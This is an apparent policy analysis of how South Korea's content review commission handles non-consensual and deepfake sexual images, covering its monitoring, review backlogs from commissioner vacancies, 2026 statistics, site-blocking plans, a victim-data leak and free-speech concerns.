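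The KCC can act against companies that avoid their technical duties. In March 2021 it decided to cancel the registration of webhard companies in a case involving videos from Cho's "Doctor's Room". Police found that one operator, Double I Soft, had run a members-only club behind a seemingly legal webhard. The company also deliberately avoided two on-site inspections, according to Asia Economy's *KCC Decides to Cancel Registration of Webhard Companies for Secondary Distribution*.

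The laws very probably do not require platforms to filter private chats. The Commission's founding law similarly limits its corrective requests to information "disclosed to the public and distributed via telecommunication circuits", which excludes an ordinary conversation between two people.

Invitation-only rooms are harder to classify. In November 2024 the government announced that it would interpret existing laws actively and treat giving an open channel's link or password to an unspecified number of people as distributing illegal footage. Under this interpretation, a platform cannot avoid its duties merely because a channel has a password. The interpretation suits rooms whose organisers advertise for members, but it is hard to apply to rooms like Cho's most expensive ones, where organisers checked each buyer's identity. It also does not give anyone a way to see inside invitation-only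 rooms.

### Automated monitoring

The Commission's monitoring software searches for keywords around the clock. It opens target websites through a virtual PC, a simulated computer running on a server, then collects and stores what it finds, along with screenshots. Because the software connects to the review system, staff do not have to re-enter each case.

Keyword search saves the most time on sites where uploaders label their files openly, often with a victim's name or a term such as "hidden camera". It is likely to miss images with neutral titles or new slang. It also cannot cover chat rooms that the software cannot enter, so victims' reports remain essential for much of what circulates on messaging apps.

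The victim support centre has a separate system with more advanced image analysis. In April 2026 the gender equality ministry announced that the centre would automate deletion requests to about 20,000 websites and expected to spend less than a minute on each case, according to Asia Economy's *Digital Sexual Crime Materials Automatically Detected and Reported 24/7 by AI*. The centre's software reads text inside images, assesses nudity and compares similar pictures. Another tool identifies deepfakes that people can no longer recognise by eye. In a pilot, the daily amount of child and youth exploitation material collected per staff member rose more than 2.7 times. The Commission's keyword search finds an image by the words around it, so the Commission could use similar tools. It has said it will introduce AI into its review work but has given few details.

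### The reorganisation of 31 August 2026

In its first reorganisation under its new name, the Commission expanded the digital sexual crime bureau into a bureau for electronic review. One of its teams deals only with digital sexual crime. A second handles gambling, illegal finance and copyright infringement, and a third handles drugs and material that encourages suicide. A new digital innovation team brings together technical staff who had worked in different departments.

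Another bureau still handles defamation and content that is harmful but not clearly illegal, and commissioners discuss those cases in person. The Commission reasons that some content needs quick action while other content needs deliberation. A sexual image shared without consent does more damage the longer it stays online, and commissioners can often judge it from the image and the victim's report. Defamation may depend on whether a statement is true and why someone published it, so commissioners need time to hear and weigh arguments. Blocking a statement by mistake can also suppress legitimate criticism.

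The division makes sense for sexual images and most gambling sites. It is less convincing for copyright, where a website may have a licence that reviewers don't know about, and for suicide, where a harmful post can be hard to tell apart from a request for help. Daily votes on hundreds of cases would leave little time to notice such details.

Electronic review also makes the Commission's work harder to observe. Under the 2015 text of the founding law, its meetings are open to the public unless it votes to close them for reasons such as protecting someone's reputation. That exception is much easier to apply to sexual images, since few victims would want the public present, than to gambling sites.

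The government wants to block websites faster when they return under a new address. On 20 August 2026 it announced that the Commission would seek to treat sites identical or similar to ones it has reviewed as already reviewed, iNews24 reported. The government also plans to let the gender equality minister ask network operators directly to block sites that repeatedly ignore deletion requests. The minister could then get a site blocked even when the Commission has no commissioners to vote on it.

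## How well does the system work?

In the first half of 2026, the Commission issued 33,869 corrective requests about digital sexual crime information, and platforms voluntarily removed another 18,643 items, almost double the previous year's figure. Commissioners made all the corrective requests in about 11 weeks because they had no review subcommittee until mid-April. Almost two-thirds of the requests concerned cases left over from a ten-month gap in the Commission's membership. The Commission can work quickly when it has commissioners, but its output is small compared with the number of videos still online.

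### What the 2026 figures measure

박 breaks the total down into 18,604 requests about illegally filmed material, 16,179 about deepfakes and 86 about other material. These add up to 1,000 more than the total. The deepfake figure is almost certainly a misprint for 15,179, which gives the right sum and matches the 44.8% share reported in the same article.

The largest group of deepfakes put Korean celebrities, such as pop idols, into pornographic videos. This may partly reflect how the Commission searches, since keyword monitoring finds a fake labeled with a famous name far more easily than a fake of a student that classmates share in a private chat.

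Deepfake cases rose from 1,913 in 2021 to 23,109 in 2024, then fell to 15,808 in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). There were 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. The newspaper describes these as cases received, but Lee Yeon-hee, the lawmaker who obtained the data, describes them as reviews. If Lee is right, the number may have fallen in 2025 only because commissioners stopped voting that summer, and part of the 2026 rise comes from the backlog they left.

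A corrective request counts the same whether an operator deletes the file or Korean networks block the address. Between 2018 and August 2020, only 0.2% of reviewed cases ended in deletion at the source. The 2026 totals do not separate deletions from blocks. They also do not show whether a video reappeared, because each new address counts as a new case.

Evidence on speed is weaker still. 박 reports in the online newspaper Pressian that Kim Byeong-jun, who heads the Commission's team for preventing the spread of such material, told a forum in August 2026 that it reviews and blocks an image within 24 hours of learning about it. That describes the intended practice, but the half-year results don't include an average processing time or the share of cases that met the target. Nearly all of the 21,961 requests from the backlog, 65% of the half-year total, must have missed it.

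### Why review stops without commissioners

Only commissioners can issue a corrective request, and the subcommittee cannot issue one without them because its members are also commissioners. When commissioners' terms end and nobody replaces them, the Commission continues to receive reports but can no longer have access to the content blocked.

This happened on 30 January 2021. Cha's *Amid Flood of Digital Sex Crimes... Broadcasting Review Committee 5th Term Delayed* reports that the People Power Party, then in opposition, refused to recommend commissioners until the President's office disclosed its own candidates. The ruling party called the demand unprecedented. Cha's *Controversy Over the Delayed Launch of the 5th Term* reports that the Commission apologised to victims at the end of March, when 70,000 reviews were pending. By early May about 90,000 cases were waiting, though this number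 covered every kind of online content.

In the meantime, staff relied more on voluntary removal. Between 30 January and 6 May 2021 they got 6,806 items deleted or blocked, of which 3,635 were digital sexual crime information. The total averaged about 70 items a day, compared with 40 a day in 2020. Voluntary removal did not help victims whose images were on sites that ignored the requests. According to Kim, in *KCSC's First Task After Official Launch*, the subcommittee's first decision when commissioners returned in August was to block 52 cases on overseas sites, where the videos had stayed online despite repeated requests.

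The next gap lasted about ten months, compared with just over six for the previous one. Kim Byeong-jun attributed it to the end of the commissioners' terms, while Pressian, in a headline of 25 September 2025, blamed the resignation of the chair, Ryu Hee-rim. Both may be right, since each departure left fewer people to vote. The successor commission took over midway through the gap, but review did not restart until April 2026.

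On 26 September 2025, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that reports of digital sexual crime had passed 7,000 and the Commission could not respond. The day before, Pressian had reported in a headline that reports had already exceeded the previous year's total. The 7,000 therefore probably includes reports from early 2025, when commissioners could still vote, so fewer than 7,000 likely went unanswered. The later backlog was far larger than 7,000, presumably because most of it came from the Commission's own monitoring or from reports that listed several addresses.

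### Clearing 69,126 cases

The Commission announced on 19 May 2026 that it had cleared the backlog within five weeks of forming the new subcommittee. The first 47,165 cases were voluntary removals, for which staff chose cases where the image was clearly illegal and the victim needed urgent help, DigitalToday reports. Commissioners issued corrective requests for the other 21,961. Of these, 11,338 concerned illegal filming, 10,567 deepfakes and 56 other material, such as sexual uses of a person's likeness.

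The 47,165 voluntary removals are puzzling. They need no vote, so staff could have requested them during the gap, as they did in 2021. The total is also two and a half times the 18,643 that the Commission counted for the whole half-year. Both facts would make sense if staff had obtained most of the removals in 2025 and the Commission had counted them only after clearing the backlog. But Kim Byeong-jun told the August forum that staff had been unable to do anything for victims during the gap, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The half-year figure may instead use a narrower definition of voluntary removal.

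The 21,961 corrective requests are better evidence of how fast commissioners can work. At the Commission's stated average of 900 cases a day, voting on them would have taken about 24 days. If the backlog built up evenly over ten months, it grew by only about 230 cases a day. Commissioners can therefore keep up with the cases that reach them, and delays on the scale of 2025 and 2026 come mainly from empty seats. In 2021 the Commission's secretary general, Min Kyung-jung, wrote to parliamentary leaders and publicly urged them to fill the seats, but the vacancies lasted until August.

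### What evaluations of the wider response found

In *Analysis of Changes in Digital Sex Crimes and Evaluation of Policy Implementation*, Kim, Kim and Hong (2024) of South Korea's national crime research institute evaluated the laws that parliament passed after the Nth Room case. They used police statistics, offender registration data, court judgments and platforms' transparency reports, and interviewed police officers, Commission officials and victim support organisations.

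Police recorded 7,935 digital sexual crimes in 2019, 9,698 in 2020 and 13,039 in 2021. Their share of all sex crimes rose from 25.2% to 39.1% over that period. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to broader criminal laws and stricter policing. They are probably right, so the numbers cannot show whether the laws deterred anyone. The data also end only a year after the laws passed.

Figures from the victim support centre are more revealing about where the images went. The table gives the number of deletion cases it handled.

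| Where the images appeared | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites | 26,170 | 38,332 | 95,485 |
| File-sharing services | 29,359 | 5,152 | 4,158 |
| Social networks | 4,337 | 65,894 | 31,053 |
| All platforms | 95,083 | 158,760 | 213,602 |

Cases on file-sharing services, which include Korean webhards, fell by 82% in 2020. Parliament passed the new laws only that year, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Cases on adult sites then more than doubled by 2022. Distributors may have moved from services that Korean authorities can regulate to sites they cannot. But the centre also helped nearly four times as many victims in 2022 as in 2019, and it would have found more images for that reason alone.

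Kim and colleagues found that internet companies mostly complied with deletion duties but published too little detail in their transparency reports. They recommended a single body to coordinate victim support, checks on whether upload filters work, and a duty on companies to report illegal material to the police. The government was still planning a reporting duty two years later.

The institute's researchers did not list victims among their interviewees. Human Rights Watch's *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021) draws on 38 interviews, 12 of them with survivors, and 554 responses to an online survey. Human Rights Watch shared the survey mainly on social media, so the respondents do not represent all survivors. It collected the responses before the 2020 laws.

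Its main finding, which does not depend on those laws, is that getting an image removed gave survivors no lasting sense of security, because anyone who had seen it could have kept a screenshot and might post it again. Survivors were also expected to collect evidence and search for their own images, which kept them immersed in the abuse. The victim support centre now does much more of that searching. *Placing Survivors First* (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025), a UN study written in partnership with the institute that houses the centre, lists staff burnout from deletion work among the problems of the Korean model.

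### Can item-by-item review keep up?

In August 2026 the government published a study of 34,628 illegal sites. The victim support centre had collected their addresses between May 2018 and May 2026 while helping victims, iNews24 reports. Of these, 6,683 (19%) were still reachable. Anyone in South Korea could open 3,832 of them over an ordinary connection, and another 2,851 through a virtual private network (VPN).

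Some of the other 81% have probably moved to new addresses, and it is unclear how many closed because of anything the Korean authorities did, so the figure may overstate the system's success. Of the surviving sites, 43% could be reached only with a VPN, so blocking appears to have worked as designed on them. The remaining 57% were open to everyone.

Of the reachable sites, 1,316 operated in Korean or had a category for Korean material, and officials estimated that these sites held 2.15 million videos of Koreans. At the rate of the first half of 2026, counting both corrective requests and voluntary removals, the Commission would need about 20 years to deal with them all, even if nobody uploaded anything new. The estimate probably includes many copies and perhaps some legal videos. If only one in ten were a distinct, illegal video, the work would still take about two years.

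Removing individual videos also does little harm to the business behind them. Officials counted 40,686 banner advertisements on 1,674 sites, and almost 80% promoted gambling, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). In police cases covering 126 sites, revenue totaled 30.4 billion won. Free sites keep backup copies of their content elsewhere, while membership sites reward active users with points, which encourages them to upload more. Officials also identified 385 groups of sites that probably share an operator, some with more than 20 sites each.

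### The plan to block whole sites faster

When a site moves to a new address, the system currently treats it as a new case. Staff must capture it and commissioners must vote on it again, while the operator only needs another domain name. The government plans to treat identical or similar sites as already reviewed, which would end this repetition. AI would predict how operators change their addresses and find the copies.

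This would remove the operator's main advantage when the new site is an exact copy. The word "similar" is harder to apply because two sites may use the same design but carry different videos. The government has not explained how closely they must match or who would check. A wrong match could block a site whose content no commissioner has seen.

A proposed emergency power would let the gender equality minister ask SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus directly to block a site that keeps ignoring deletion requests. This would have been useful during the latest gap, but ministerial appointments can stall too. Yong Hye-in, the nominee for the post, withdrew on 13 September 2026 after 14 days, and Newspim reported that the withdrawal had unsettled the ministry's plans on digital sexual crime.

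Faster blocking would not stop people who use VPNs, so other parts of the plan target the operators and their income. The government wants to make running such a site a crime in itself, since courts now treat operators as accomplices and often give them suspended sentences. It would also ban advertising on the sites, freeze their bank accounts and set up a special police team. South Korea has 127 cyber sexual crime investigators, but they mostly work on cases that victims report.

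More than 99% of the sites use servers abroad, so finding the original files will remain difficult. The government is considering whether to let investigators hack into sites to collect evidence and delete the originals. Unlike a Korean block, this could remove the files themselves, but it raises legal problems when the server is in another country. Many of these measures also need new legislation.

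### When a removal request exposes the victim

The voluntary requests that make up so much of the Commission's work can expose the details of victims who seek help. 박 reported in September 2026 that Google had given an outside organisation information about victims from requests to remove sexual images, and that the organisation had published it on its website.

The Commission learned of this on 26 August. It asked the site to delete 42 posts and sought to block 16 of them, after an application from the gender equality ministry. It also asked Google to remove related search results. The number of posts does not show how many victims were affected. The Commission asked Google to deal with posts about the Commission's earlier requests, so at least some of the exposed material probably came from those requests and not only from victims writing to Google directly.

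In September the Commission alerted three international networks of hotlines and regulators and asked whether other countries had seen similar cases. It also wrote to overseas operators and to Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites, telling them to keep such information separate and not share it. These demands are sensible, but the Commission had been sending sensitive details to foreign companies for years. Sending less would protect victims better than relying on each recipient's promise, since an operator needs an image's address to delete it but seldom needs the victim's name.

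### Should the measure of success be recovery?

Kim Yeo-jin, who heads a victims' organisation called the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, argued at the August 2026 forum that governments had spent ten years presenting deletion totals as achievements. Victims see those totals while their own images remain online and nobody has identified the offender. Heo Min-suk, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, wanted the government to measure when victims' suffering ended and how quickly they returned to normal life.

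Kim Byeong-jun's account of the gap helps answer Heo's proposal to measure recovery. Each of the roughly 69,000 waiting cases involved a person the Commission could not help, and few people can recover while their images keep spreading. The Commission also has no power to provide counselling or catch offenders, so Heo's proposal makes most sense as a test of the government's whole response. The time until an image disappears and the share of images that return would be more useful measures of the Commission's own work than the number of deletions or victims' recovery.

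Court rulings also affect recovery. Cho Seung-no, a Seoul police investigator, told the forum that the Supreme Court had recently ruled that a child's face on an adult's body does not count as child sexual exploitation material. Making child sexual exploitation material carries at least seven years in prison, whereas making a sexual deepfake carries at most seven years or a fine of 50 million won. The Commission can still act on such images as deepfakes.

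### Do the Commission's powers threaten free speech?

Politicians choose the commissioners, who can restrict material before a court rules on it. Critics have good reason to worry, given the Commission's record under Ryu Hee-rim. Courts cancelled all 30 legal sanctions it imposed on broadcasters while he was chair, according to Edaily's *"류희림 방심위" 법정제재 30건, 모두 취소됐다* (2026). In February 2024, the Commission also asked platforms to delete and block an edited video in which President Yoon Suk-yeol appeared to criticise himself.

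Defenders can answer that sexual images are different because criminal law defines the category, the question is usually whether the person shown consented, and a mistaken removal rarely suppresses a political opinion. The cancelled sanctions also show that courts can correct the Commission.

That answer is convincing for most individual images, but the courts are a weaker safeguard here than for broadcasters, because a television station knows about a sanction and can afford to sue, while an anonymous uploader or foreign site operator is unlikely to sue. In spring 2026 commissioners issued corrective requests in all 21,961 backlog cases that reached them. Staff may have sent them only clear cases, or commissioners may have voted too quickly to notice mistakes. Outsiders cannot easily check which happened, because publishing the images would harm the victims again.
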